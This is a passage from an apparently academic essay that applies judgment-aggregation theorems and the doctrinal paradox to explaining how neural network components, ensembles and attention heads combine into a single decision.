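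The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "Dallas", the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave completions that were not capitals. These results match the Colosseum example, where removing either component leaves an answer that satisfies only the other requirement. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

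In the Dallas case, however, the sum does not overrule every component, because the "say Austin" features favour the actual answer. Much of the combining happens before the final sum, when the "Texas" and "say a capital" features activate the late "say Austin" features.

Models also do not always add up separate requirements at the last moment. When Haiku ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected features for rhyme and features for meaning to reinforce each other on the final word. They report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample. The Dallas example therefore shows that joint support occurs in a commercial model, but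 not how common it is.

### Ensembles that give an answer none of their members would

Ensembles offer the most direct test, because each member is a complete model that can answer alone. If the program takes the most common first choice, at least one member must have ranked the winner first. If it averages probabilities, it can pick an answer that no member ranks first. Suppose one model gives Rome 50 per cent, Italy 40 and Spain 10, and another gives Spain 50, Italy 40 and Rome 10. Italy wins with an average of 40 per cent, while Rome and Spain get 30 each.

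An answer that no member ranks first can win only with an average probability below 50 per cent, because a member that ranks another answer first must give the winner less than 50 per cent. If an ensemble is more than 50 per cent confident in an answer, at least one member therefore ranks that answer first. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves the related result that an averaged ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members.

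Low averages do occur in ensembles of language models. *When to Ensemble* (2025) explains that models which split words into tokens differently can spread one word's probability over several tokens, leaving even the top token below 50 per cent. It also notes that the geometric mean, which multiplies the models' probabilities and then takes a root, heavily penalises any token to which one model gives a low probability. This favours tokens that are plausible under all the models.

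The geometric mean matters here because adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. On its own, the Colosseum component's scores of 5, 4 and 0 give probabilities of about 73 per cent for Rome, 27 for Italy and 0.5 for Spain. The country component gives the same probabilities with Rome and Spain swapped. Averaging the probabilities would put Italy last, at 27 per cent against 37 each for Rome and Spain, but adding the logits gives Italy 91 per cent. A transformer can therefore be highly confident in an answer that no component ranks first, while an ensemble that averages probabilities cannot.

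The method of choosing the final token also matters. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the program draws the next token at random from the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Each token has the same chance as if the program had picked one model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and drawn from that model alone, so no compromise between models is needed to explain any single token. A compromise arises only when the program always takes the token with the highest average.

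No published study appears to measure how often averaged ensembles choose a class that none of their members ranks first. Existing studies count related events. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures how often two members are both wrong and choose different classes. A third class is most likely to win when members disagree in this way, but the measure does not compare the members' choices with the ensemble's.

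Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers. Two models trained in very different ways had accuracies of 76.5 and 75.5 per cent, but reached 83.4 per cent when combined. The researchers attribute such gains to images where exactly one model is right and the ensemble gives that model's answer, and they assume that the ensemble is wrong whenever both models are. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of images from closely similar categories, explicitly states the assumption that combining models will fail on a set of images if none of the models is right about them.

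That assumption holds for a vote on first choices but not for averaged probabilities, which the study also uses. If Italy is the correct answer in the example above, the average is right even though both models are wrong. Researchers could use the saved predictions of almost any ensemble to measure how often it picks an answer that no member ranks first. The share of predictions whose highest average probability is below 50 per cent would give an upper limit on that rate.

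### Why the full scores explain what the favourites cannot

The six scores in the table for the Colosseum example, together with the fact that the network adds them, show why it answered "Italy". Italy wins by three points, Rome loses because of the country component, and Spain loses because of the Colosseum component. Someone who knew only that the two components favour Rome and Spain could not work out the network's answer. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument seems plausible if we reduce each component to its favourite in this way, because a list of parts that all favour other answers seems unable to explain the decision.

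The same is true of the last step in a transformer. A complete list of the direct contributions to every candidate answer, including the initial code's, correctly describes that step even if no component ranks the chosen answer first. The list does not explain why each component produced the output it did.

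## Impossibility theorems for question-by-question voting

An explanation of a network often covers several questions. An analyst might report that a network detected that a number is even, detected that it is divisible by 3, and therefore answered that it is divisible by 6. If the network settled each question by a majority vote of its components, it could reach the same contradiction as a court that takes a majority vote in every column of the contract table. A series of theorems shows that changing how the votes are counted rarely solves this problem as long as the group settles each question separately.

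### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit consider a group of two or more members and an agenda that includes two logically unconnected propositions *p* and *q*, the conjunction "*p* and *q*", and its negation. In the contract case, *p* is "the contract was valid", *q* is "the defendant breached it", and the conjunction amounts to liability. They place four conditions on the aggregation rule:

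- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's own judgment set is always complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members swap judgment sets with one another.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition and every profile.

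No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting with an odd number of members meets all of them except collective rationality, because the group's judgments can be inconsistent.

The contract table is enough to prove the theorem for three members. Judges X and Z accept *p*, judges X and Y accept *q*, and judges Y and Z accept not-(*p* and *q*). Under systematicity, the verdict on each proposition depends only on who supports it, and under anonymity, only the number of supporters matters. Each of the three propositions has two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept not-*p*, not-*q* and "*p* and *q*", which is also a contradiction.

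This argument doesn't assume majority rule, so it also applies to a rule that follows the minority or one that accepts whatever an odd number of judges accept. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, extends it to any larger odd number of members. With five members, suppose two accept both *p* and *q*, one accepts only *p*, one accepts only *q*, and one accepts neither. Each of the three propositions then has three supporters. With an even number of members, the problem can arise with a single question, because half may accept *p* and half not-*p*, and equal support forces the group to accept both or neither.

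A higher threshold avoids the contradiction but leaves questions undecided. For the contract agenda, Endriss shows that the group's judgments are always consistent if a proposition needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members. With 30 members, 21 votes is the lowest threshold that guarantees consistency. The three judges would have to be unanimous, and since they disagree about every question, the court could not decide any of them.

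Giving members unequal weights does not solve the problem either. Mongin reports that Pauly and van Hees strengthened the theorem in 2006 by replacing anonymity with the weaker condition that no member is a dictator, someone whose judgment set the group always adopts. If the judges' votes have weights of 4, 3 and 2, any two judges still outweigh the third, so the contract profile produces the same contradiction. With weights of 5, 2 and 2, the court is always consistent, but only because the first judge outvotes the other two on every question.

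Systematicity is the condition most open to criticism. Mongin argues that it has no normative standing because it ignores differences in meaning between propositions. A court might reasonably want stronger support for a finding of liability than for a finding that a contract was valid, and systematicity forbids this.

### How logical links produce a dictator

Later theorems weaken systematicity to *independence*, which requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, so the group may use a different rule for each question. They also replace anonymity with *unanimity preservation*, which requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) presents the main result as a "canonical theorem" with three versions. All three keep universal domain and collective rationality, and in each, only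 a dictatorship meets the conditions if the propositions on the agenda have enough logical links.

Nehring and Puppe's version also requires monotonicity, which means that extra support for a proposition never makes the group drop it. Dokow and Holzman don't require monotonicity, but they add one condition on the agenda. Dietrich and Mongin require independence only for the premises, but still require the group to accept any proposition that every member accepts. They prove that if the premises are linked closely enough, one member's judgments on the premises always become the group's.

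One proposition *conditionally entails* another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, implies the second, and those other propositions are consistent both with the first and with the denial of the second. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other.

The contract agenda is path-connected if the judges vote on the law as well as the facts. Let *L* be the proposition that the defendant is liable if, and only if, the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Even "the contract was valid" then leads to its own negation in two steps:

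1. If the contract was valid, the defendant breached it and the defendant is not liable, then *L* is false.
2. If *L* is false, the defendant breached the contract and the defendant is liable, then the contract was not valid.

The steps use different helpers ("not liable" in one and "liable" in the other), so nobody has to accept the whole chain at once. Dokow and Holzman also require the agenda to contain an inconsistent set of propositions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed, and also if some two of them are replaced by their negations. The set {valid, breach, *L*, not liable} qualifies, because negating "valid" and "breach" gives {not valid, no breach, *L*, not liable}, which is consistent.

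*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sketches why such links lead to a dictator. A set of members is a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members do. Suppose *p* conditionally entails *q*, and some coalition wins for *p*. Let its members accept both *p* and *q*, let everyone else reject both, and let all members accept the helpers. The group accepts *p* because the coalition wins for it, and accepts the helpers because everyone does. To be consistent, the group must also accept *q*, which only the coalition supports, so the coalition wins for *q* too. In a path-connected agenda, chains of these links run in both directions between any two propositions, so the same coalitions win for every proposition.

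Winning coalitions can then be reduced to a single member. Suppose judges X and Z form a winning coalition, and so do judges X and Y. In the contract profile, the court then accepts that the contract was valid and that the defendant breached it. Since all the judges accept *L*, the court must find the defendant liable, but only judge X supports that finding. Judge X alone is therefore a winning coalition. In a larger group, the overlap of any two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. If a winning coalition has two or more members and one of them cannot win alone, then by completeness everyone else in the group forms a winning coalition. The overlap of these two coalitions is a smaller winning coalition without that member. Repeating this step leaves one member, who decides every question.

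### Several premises and one conclusion

Courts do not usually vote on the law. Mongin shows that if the judges take *L* for granted and vote only on validity, breach and liability, the agenda is no longer path-connected. A group that must answer these three questions can then avoid a dictator, although few voting rules allow this.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, study agendas made up of premises and the conclusions they determine. They require independence, monotonicity, and that every consistent judgment set be a possible result. For the contract agenda, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships and *oligarchies*. In an oligarchy, the group gives a default answer, here "no", unless every member of a fixed set, the oligarchs, answers "yes". If all three judges are oligarchs, the court in our example finds no valid contract, no breach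 and no liability. These findings are consistent, but a majority of the judges disagrees with the first two.

Oligarchies work for this agenda because liability requires both premises, so the oligarchs all accept liability exactly when they all accept each premise. If either premise is enough for the conclusion, an oligarchy works with "yes" as the default. Oligarchies fail if the conclusion is that two premises have the same answer. Suppose one oligarch accepts only the first premise and another accepts only the second. With "no" as the default, the group rejects both premises, which makes the answers the same, but it must also deny that they are the same because both oligarchs do. Nehring and Puppe prove that only dictatorships work for an agenda with this conclusion. The same is true if a conclusion requires one premise together with at least one of two others.

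Conclusions that depend on a total also rule out oligarchies. In one example, a university department will hire a candidate whose scores for research and teaching add up to at least 10. Some members award 4 for research and 6 for teaching, and the rest award 6 and 4. All members agree that the total is at least 10, but a rule that grants only the points on which they all agree awards 4 and 4, a total of 8.

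Allowing an occasional contradiction gives a group little extra freedom in choosing a voting rule. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) concerns rules that respect a conjunction with high probability when the members' votes are random. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), such a rule must be close to an oligarchy, and this guarantee, unlike that of an earlier result by Nehama, does not weaken as the group grows.

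Majority voting often produces contradictions when a conclusion requires two premises. If three members each decide on each premise by tossing a fair coin, 6 of the 64 equally likely profiles lead to a contradiction. In a very large group, the share approaches one quarter. Both premises win a majority about a quarter of the time, but the conclusion almost always loses because only about a quarter of the members accept both premises.

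Oligarchies also depend on favouring one answer over the other. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, call a rule unbiased if it treats every proposition and its negation alike. They prove that, for most standard agendas, an unbiased rule that preserves unanimity must be a dictatorship. One such agenda is *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", which allows oligarchies when the rule can be biased. The theorem applies even if the group uses different rules for different questions, such as simple majority voting on one and weighted voting on another.

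### What the theorems imply for explanations of a network

The theorems apply to a particular kind of explanation, which can be called a *tally explanation*. In a tally explanation, the network's verdict on every concept, and on the output, follows from the components' support for that same item. The theorems do not show that any network contradicts itself, because a network always produces an output and a single answer such as "true" cannot be inconsistent. None of the theorists above discusses explanations of networks, so this application is an inference from their results.

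Suppose a network tests for divisibility by 6, and an analyst assigns each of three components a yes-or-no position on three items: "divisible by 2", "divisible by 3" and "divisible by 6". On some input, the first component supports all three items, the second supports only "divisible by 3", and the third supports only "divisible by 2". The analyst finds from the network's final vector that the network treats the number as divisible by 2 and by 3, and the network answers "true" for divisibility by 6. A majority tally matches the network on both premises but gives the wrong answer, because only one component supports "divisible by 6". The analyst could try other thresholds or weights, and the theorems are useful because they cover all such repairs at once.

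Each condition corresponds to a claim about components:

| Condition | Claim about the network | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Every combination of consistent positions can occur across the components | Doubtful, because the components respond to the same input |
| Collective rationality | The network has a verdict on every item, and its verdicts fit together | Not guaranteed |
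| Anonymity | Only the number of supporting components matters | No, because contributions differ in size |
| Systematicity | The same pattern of support gives the same verdict on every item | No, because a component can have more weight on one item than on another |
| Independence | The verdict on an item depends only on support for that item | This is what a tally explanation asserts |
| Unanimity preservation | The network accepts any item that all components support | Yes, if support means a component's own verdict on a two-answer item and the network reads that item directly off the sum |
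| Non-dictatorship | No single component settles every item | Probably, unless the analyst treats most of the network as one component |

List and Pettit's original theorem does not apply directly to networks, because networks break anonymity and systematicity. Dietrich and List's theorem needs neither condition and allows each component to have a different weight for each concept, so it still constrains the tally explanation. If the theorem's other conditions hold, a tally that treats "yes" and "no" alike can be correct only if one component determines every answer.

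Collective rationality might fail instead. A network could represent a number as divisible by 2 and by 3 and still answer "false" when asked whether it is divisible by 6. A tally explanation of that network might be accurate and still contain a contradiction, because the network itself is inconsistent.

Components may also have no judgment on some items, as the first component of the earlier toy network has none on divisibility by 3. List and Pettit point out that their theorem still holds if incomplete or inconsistent judgment sets are allowed, because the profiles that cause the problem remain possible. The theorem does not apply if the components never have complete judgment sets. The analyst then has to decide whether a missing judgment counts as a "no".

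List suggests that the most serious drawback of giving up independence is manipulation, because a judge who opposes the verdict could vote insincerely on a premise to change it. Components have no motives, so this concern doesn't apply to a network. For a network, independence is a hypothesis about how verdicts depend on components, and a pair of inputs can refute it.

In the input above, only the first component supports "divisible by 6", and the network answers "true". On a second input, the first component could again support all three items and the other two components none, yet the network might answer "false". The answers would then differ even though the same component alone supports "divisible by 6" on both inputs, so no rule based only on which components support that item could account for both answers, whatever its weights or threshold. This test does not depend on universal domain.

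### Scores instead of yes-or-no support

A defender of tallies could reply that the two answers differ because the first component supported "divisible by 6" more strongly on the first input. This reply has some merit, because for any item the network reads directly off its final vector, a tally of scores is correct by arithmetic, even where every tally of yes-or-no positions fails.

Using scores does not guarantee, however, that verdicts on connected questions are consistent. The toy network's sum matches "divisible by 2 and by 3" because each component outputs either 0 or 1. If the first component output 2 on the input 4, the total would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the network would output "true", even though the second component output 0 because 4 is not divisible by 3. A threshold on a sum can reproduce an "and" only if the scores stay within suitable limits. The network's consistency therefore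 depends on which combinations of outputs occur, as it does for yes-or-no tallies.

### If the troublesome profiles never occur

Universal domain is the weakest point in applying the theorems to networks, because components that share an input and a training process may never produce the combinations of judgments the proofs rely on. A tally explanation could then be consistent on every input the network receives. Similarly, a court whose judges rarely disagree could vote on each question for years without a contradiction.

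Several restrictions on profiles ensure that majority voting produces consistent judgments. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved this for *unidimensional alignment*. A profile is aligned if the members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the middle member is in the majority on every proposition, so the group's judgments match that member's and are consistent. In an example by List and Pettit, three people accept only *p* and two accept only *q*. If the supporters of *p* stand on the left, the person in the middle accepts only *p*, and so does the majority.

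The contract profile cannot be aligned because all three judges would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Judge X is the only one who accepts liability, judge Y is the only one who rejects validity, and judge Z is the only one who rejects the breach, and a judge who is alone on a question must stand at an end.

Components would be aligned if they differed only in sensitivity, so that each one supports everything that less sensitive components support. Their order of sensitivity may change from one input to the next, because the condition applies to each profile separately. Components that specialise in different concepts are less likely to be aligned.

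*Value restriction*, a condition due to Dietrich and List, is less demanding. Endriss explains that majority voting is safe if every minimally inconsistent set of two or more propositions contains two that no member accepts together. A set is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but removing any one proposition makes it consistent. For the contract agenda, the set that matters is {valid, breach, not liable}, so the condition holds unless the group contains all three kinds of judge in the table: one who accepts both premises, one who accepts only validity and one who accepts only the breach. With three components, the six contradictory profiles are exactly those with one component of each kind.

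Restricting the positions open to every member, rather than the combinations that occur across members, can leave fewer possible voting rules. Nehring and Puppe show this for premises that are logically connected, such as "at least 5 points" and "at least 9 points". The connection limits what both the members and the group can consistently judge. Suppose a department wants a candidate with at least 5 but fewer than 9 points. With independent premises, a conclusion of this form would allow an oligarchy, but here only dictatorships remain. Concepts in a network are often connected in this way. For example, a number that is divisible by 6 must also be even.

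A tally that a restriction makes consistent may still be wrong about the network. For example, a network might test for divisibility by 30 with one component each for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. If a component's silence counts as "no", then on the input 30 each premise has one supporter out of three, and "divisible by 30" has none. The majority verdicts are that the number is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 30. These verdicts are consistent and satisfy value restriction, but all four are false, and the network outputs "true".

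List treats whether a real group satisfies one of these restrictions as an empirical question, and the same approach suits components. An analyst would have to fix the items and the measure of support in advance, because different measures can reverse a component's apparent position. The analyst would then record every component's position on each item, along with the network's own verdicts, over a large sample of inputs. These records would show how often each premise has majority support but the conclusion does not, and whether the network's verdict on an item ever differs between inputs with the same pattern of support for it. No published study appears to report such counts.

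The relevant profiles also depend on what the explanation is meant to cover. If it covers only ordinary inputs, it needs to account only for the profiles that occur on those inputs, but a faithful explanation that also claims to cover activation patching must be right about the profiles that patching creates. Suppose three components do not receive one another's outputs, and each takes all four possible positions on the two premises somewhere in the sample. A researcher can then create all 64 profiles, including the six contradictory ones, by replacing the components' outputs separately. Universal domain therefore holds for the patched network even if it fails for the original.

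If a tally explanation that covers these replacements treats "yes" and "no" alike and preserves unanimity, it can be correct only if a single component settles every item or the network's verdicts sometimes conflict. The replacements may well cause such conflicts, since they create combinations that never occurred in training. But if the verdicts stay consistent and no single component settles them all, at least one verdict must depend on more than the components' yes-or-no support for that item.

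## Premise-based and conclusion-based procedures

A group can avoid the contradictions of question-by-question voting by voting on only some of the questions. Under the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member privately derives a conclusion, and the group votes only on the conclusions. A neural network can combine its components in either way, and its decision needs a different explanation in each case.

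### What each procedure gives up

*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) defines the premise-based procedure as one in which the group infers the conclusion from the premises, and the conclusion-based procedure as one in which each member does so alone.

The conclusion-based procedure produces a decision without collective reasons for it. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that it leaves the premises unspecified, so a court that uses it in the contract case finds the defendant not liable without deciding whether the contract was valid. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says this may be enough in law but is unacceptable as a general method.

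The premise-based procedure gives reasons for the group's conclusion, but it works only when the questions divide into premises and conclusions, and they do not always. It also takes control over the conclusion away from the members, since the group can reach one that most or even all of them reject.

### A panel that awards damages against every judge's view

The economist Klaus Nehring studied when voting on premises can lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) opens with an example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for negligence. The law requires damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, behaved negligently, and thereby caused the plaintiff's loss.

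| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge I | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge II | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge III | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Panel, voting on premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The court with three grounds for liability shows the same pattern. The result conflicts with the Pareto principle, the rule in economics that a group should choose an outcome if all its members prefer it. The panel also can't claim to know something its members don't, because Nehring assumes every judge knows the others' opinions.

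How often a unanimous overruling occurs depends on how the judgments arise. If three judges decided each of three premises by tossing a fair coin, only 6 of the 512 possible profiles would produce one. In a panel of 101 such judges, the chance would be below one in 700,000, because at least one judge would almost certainly accept all three premises. These figures do not apply to components that specialise, since each may regularly lack one particular premise. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), it is unclear even for human groups whether paradoxes of this family are a significant concern in practice.

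### Which decisions are safe from unanimous overruling

Nehring asks whether a group could protect itself by changing how it decides each premise. His results require independence, monotonicity and unanimity preservation, as do some of the theorems on question-by-question voting. He applies these conditions only to the premises, so the group doesn't vote separately on the conclusion. He also assumes that members can hold any combination of views on the premises, and that accepting one more premise never turns a positive decision into a negative one.

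If a decision requires all of *K* premises, the group can avoid overruling every member by accepting a premise only when more than a 1 − 1/*K* share of the members vote for it. In the damages case, which has three premises, this means more than two-thirds. If the group accepts all three, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so those who reject at least one premise are fewer than the whole group, and at least one member must accept all three and favour damages. With two premises, a simple majority is enough, so the court in the contract case can overrule most of its judges but never all of them.

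The voting threshold has to suit the decision. Suppose any one of the three premises were enough for damages, and each judge accepted a different one. All three judges would favour damages, but a panel that required more than two-thirds of the votes to accept a premise would reject every premise and refuse damages.

Some decisions need at least *L* of *K* premises, where *L* is more than 1 and less than *K*. When a decision needs two of three premises, majority voting on the premises cannot overturn a unanimous view of the decision. If all *n* members of an odd-numbered group favour the decision, each accepts at least two premises, so the premises receive at least 2*n* votes in total. If majorities rejected two of the premises, those two would have fewer than *n* votes between them and the third would have at most *n*, so the total would be less than 2*n*. The same argument applies to rejections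 when all members oppose the decision.

With four premises, majority voting on each premise no longer protects a unanimous view of the decision. Suppose a decision in favour requires at least two premises, and three members all accept the fourth premise plus a different one of the first three. Every member favours the decision, but only the fourth premise has a majority, so the group decides against. If the group instead accepted any premise with at least one vote, the opposite could happen. Were each member to accept only one premise, and each a different one, all three would oppose the decision, but the group would accept three premises and decide in favour.

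When a conclusion requires at least *L* of *K* premises, Nehring derives two limits on the average threshold, expressed as a share of the votes, for rules that count all members equally. The threshold must be at least 1 − 1/*L* to protect a unanimous "no" and at most 1/(*K* − *L* + 1) to protect a unanimous "yes". For two out of three premises, both limits are one half. For two out of four, the minimum is one half and the maximum is one third, so no threshold satisfies both. He proves that with four or more premises, every rule except a dictatorship can overrule a unanimous group, even if the members' votes carry unequal weights.

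His most general result concerns decisions he calls indecomposable, for which no single premise is necessary or sufficient. If an indecomposable decision depends on five or more premises, every non-dictatorial rule can overrule a unanimous group. A few indecomposable decisions with fewer premises avoid this problem. For instance, if the decision requires "both *a* and *b*, or both *c* and *d*", majority voting on the premises never overrules a unanimous group.

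Decisions that do have necessary or sufficient premises allow more safe rules. If we can remove the premises one at a time until none is left, each being necessary or sufficient for the decision that remains, then there is a safe rule that treats all members equally and gives nobody a veto. However, its thresholds may be high. For one such decision with six premises, at least one premise needs a 90 per cent majority to be accepted or to be rejected, whereas five-sixths would be enough if the decision simply required all six.

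### Specialists, probabilities and a rule that avoids the problem

Nehring's results on expertise are the most relevant to networks, whose components often specialise. Suppose a decision requires two premises, and a group of two lets each member decide one of them. If each accepts only the premise in his or her own field, both oppose the decision but the group makes it. Nehring takes this example from Dietrich and List and proves that a group can make a decision all its members oppose whenever two premises depend on entirely separate sets of experts, whatever the decision. Milder specialisation can create the same risk. If the group decides each premise by weighted majority vote, the risk exists whenever members' influence differs enough between premises to change which coalitions can win.

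The problem also arises when judgments are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. In another of Nehring's examples, two partners consider an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other gives them 10 and 90. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9 per cent, just too low to invest. Averaging their estimates gives each event a probability of 50 per cent, so the chance of success becomes 25 per cent and the partnership invests. Taking the geometric mean for each event avoids the problem in this example, but Nehring constructs a decision with six events for which no rule that treats the partners equally and handles each event separately can avoid it.

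A group can always avoid overruling its members' unanimous judgments by giving up separate votes on the premises. The *maxmin rule* considers every consistent set of judgments on the premises and conclusion together, and picks the set whose least popular judgment has the most support. It never overrules a unanimous group, because any set that did so would contain a judgment with no support.

Nehring illustrates the problem with seven judges and two premises, duty and negligence. At first three judges accept duty, four accept negligence and two accept both, so under the maxmin rule the panel finds negligence but no duty, and awards no damages. Two judges who had rejected both premises then come to accept duty. The majority judgments now conflict, and the rule drops the weakest of them, the four-to-three finding of negligence. The panel therefore finds no negligence, although no judge has changed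 their mind about it. Nehring calls this new finding a post-hoc rationalisation of the refusal to award damages. It results from the refusal, so it would be wrong to cite it as the panel's reason.

### When the two procedures can agree

In *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2010) ask when a group can respect both procedures. They call a rule premise-based if it satisfies independence and unanimity preservation on the premises, and conclusion-based if it preserves unanimity on all other propositions. Since the second condition only protects unanimous judgments, the group may still overrule a majority of its members on the conclusion.

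Their theorem that close links between premises lead to a dictator specifies three conditions. If the premises meet all of them, only a dictatorship over the premises can satisfy both definitions with complete and consistent results:

1. Some minimally inconsistent set of propositions contains at least three premises.
2. Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if we negate an even number of the premises in it.
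3. A chain of conditional entailments, passing only through premises, leads from every premise to every other, counting negated premises too.

If any of these conditions fails, some non-dictatorial rule works for a group of three or more. In the contract case, with the law taken for granted, the first condition fails because there are only two premises to combine. In the damages case, the first two conditions hold but the third fails. A judge who accepts duty and negligence but refuses damages must reject causation, yet rejecting causation never commits a judge to accepting another premise. A rule can therefore make acceptance harder than rejection, as the two-thirds threshold does. Majority voting treats acceptance and rejection alike. Dietrich and Mongin show that, among rules that treat every premise and its negation the same way, only dictatorships work when the first two conditions hold.

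The result also depends on which propositions the group takes as premises. Suppose the court in the contract case votes on validity, breach and liability, and then infers what the law is. It accepts the first two and rejects the third, so it must conclude that the law does not make a defendant liable for breaching a valid contract, although all three judges accept that it does. An analyst who labels some of a network's internal quantities as premises faces the same choice, which can determine whether the procedure overrules a unanimous judgment.

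### When overriding a unanimous group is acceptable

Nehring argues that whether it is a fault to overrule a unanimous group depends on whose interests are at stake. If the two partners are investing their own money, which he calls a case of shared self-interest, both expect to lose by being overruled, and the case for respecting their agreement is strong. If they are trustees investing for a child, they have a shared responsibility. Their preferences then carry no weight of their own, and their estimates are only evidence about which decision is best for the child.

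He argues that in the second situation the group may override a unanimous verdict, particularly when the evidence for each premise is independent of the evidence for the others. The members' verdicts then add no relevant information to their judgments on the premises. Whether all the judges reject damages depends on how their doubts are distributed, which has no bearing on whether there was a duty, negligence or causation. His argument leaves open who is to blame if the panel's verdict is wrong.

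Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, reaches a similar position. He calls an agreement spurious if people accept the same proposition for different reasons, and he requires a group to respect unanimity only on propositions that can be true in just one way. "Damages are due" is such a proposition because it requires all three premises. "No damages are due" can be true in seven ways, and each of the three judges relies on a different one, so their agreement is spurious and his principle allows the panel to override it.

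Components have no interests to protect, so Nehring's first situation cannot arise inside a network. His second argument still applies because it concerns information. If the hidden features contain everything relevant to the answer, that every component would have answered "no" is not evidence that the network's "yes" was wrong.

### The panel as a network

A small network can reproduce the panel exactly. Three attention heads each write three numbers, one for each premise:

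| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The network adds the heads' outputs, as a transformer does in its residual stream. Each of three hidden units reads one of the sums and outputs 1 if it is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. The readout adds the three units' outputs and subtracts 2.5 to get the gap between "yes" and "no", which is positive only if all three units output 1. Here they do, so the gap is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the network outputs "yes".

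Every head's own verdict is "no". If all three heads wrote what head A writes, the sums would be 3, 3 and 0, the third unit would stay inactive, and the gap would be −0.5. The same holds for the other two heads, with a different unit inactive each time. The network therefore overrules all three heads even though there are only two possible answers. A network that only adds scores cannot do this, but here the thresholds come between the heads and the readout, so the average of the heads' copied totals no longer equals the gap.

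Removing any head also gives "no". Without head A the sums are 1, 1 and 2, and only the third unit fires. All three heads are therefore pivotal for an answer that contradicts each one's own verdict. Their direct contributions are zero, because they write only to the hidden units and not to the readout. (A method that gives each head a single score for its share in the result, such as the Shapley value, would treat the three alike.)

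Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that every component is against the decision, is thus true of the heads if it refers to their own verdicts, but it is false of the hidden units. Each unit adds 1 to the gap, and three copies of any one unit would still give 0.5 and the answer "yes". Whether this network's decision went against its components depends on whether the analyst takes the heads or the units as the components, even though the computation is the same.

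### Where a design combines its parts

Whether a system resembles the panel depends on whether it combines its parts before or after they reach an answer. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes averaging classifiers' probabilities from taking a majority vote. Both methods are conclusion-based because they start from finished predictions, although averaging also takes account of confidence.

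Programs often use a conclusion-based procedure to choose among a language model's answers. In self-consistency, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes it, a program generates many responses to a question, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent one. It counts only the answers, not the steps that led to them. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) notes that this fails when only a minority of the responses are correct, and trains a model to read all the candidate solutions and write a final one. Such a model could combine a correct first step from one solution with a correct second step from another and reach an answer that none of the candidates gave, which would bring it closer to the premise-based procedure.

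Two designs for recognising objects and relations show the contrast within a single system. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) combines the features detected in an image and in its separate objects before predicting the answer. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) makes a separate prediction for each way of assigning objects to the roles in a rule, and answers "yes" if any of them is positive.

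Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a red cube, and the picture shows a red ball and a blue cube. A system that first records which features are present anywhere finds both "red" and "cube", and may wrongly answer "yes". A system that first judges each object gets "no" for both and correctly answers "no". Here the premises are not independent questions about one thing, and it is a mistake to override the unanimous "no".

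The order matters only if a nonlinear step follows the pooling, because a linear computation gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the parts are added. The only nonlinear step in a transformer's final readout is the rescaling, but an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to a vector that already contains the sum of many heads' outputs, as the hidden units do in the three-head network. Every transformer layer that contains an MLP therefore has places that resemble the premise-based procedure.

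### Concept bottleneck models

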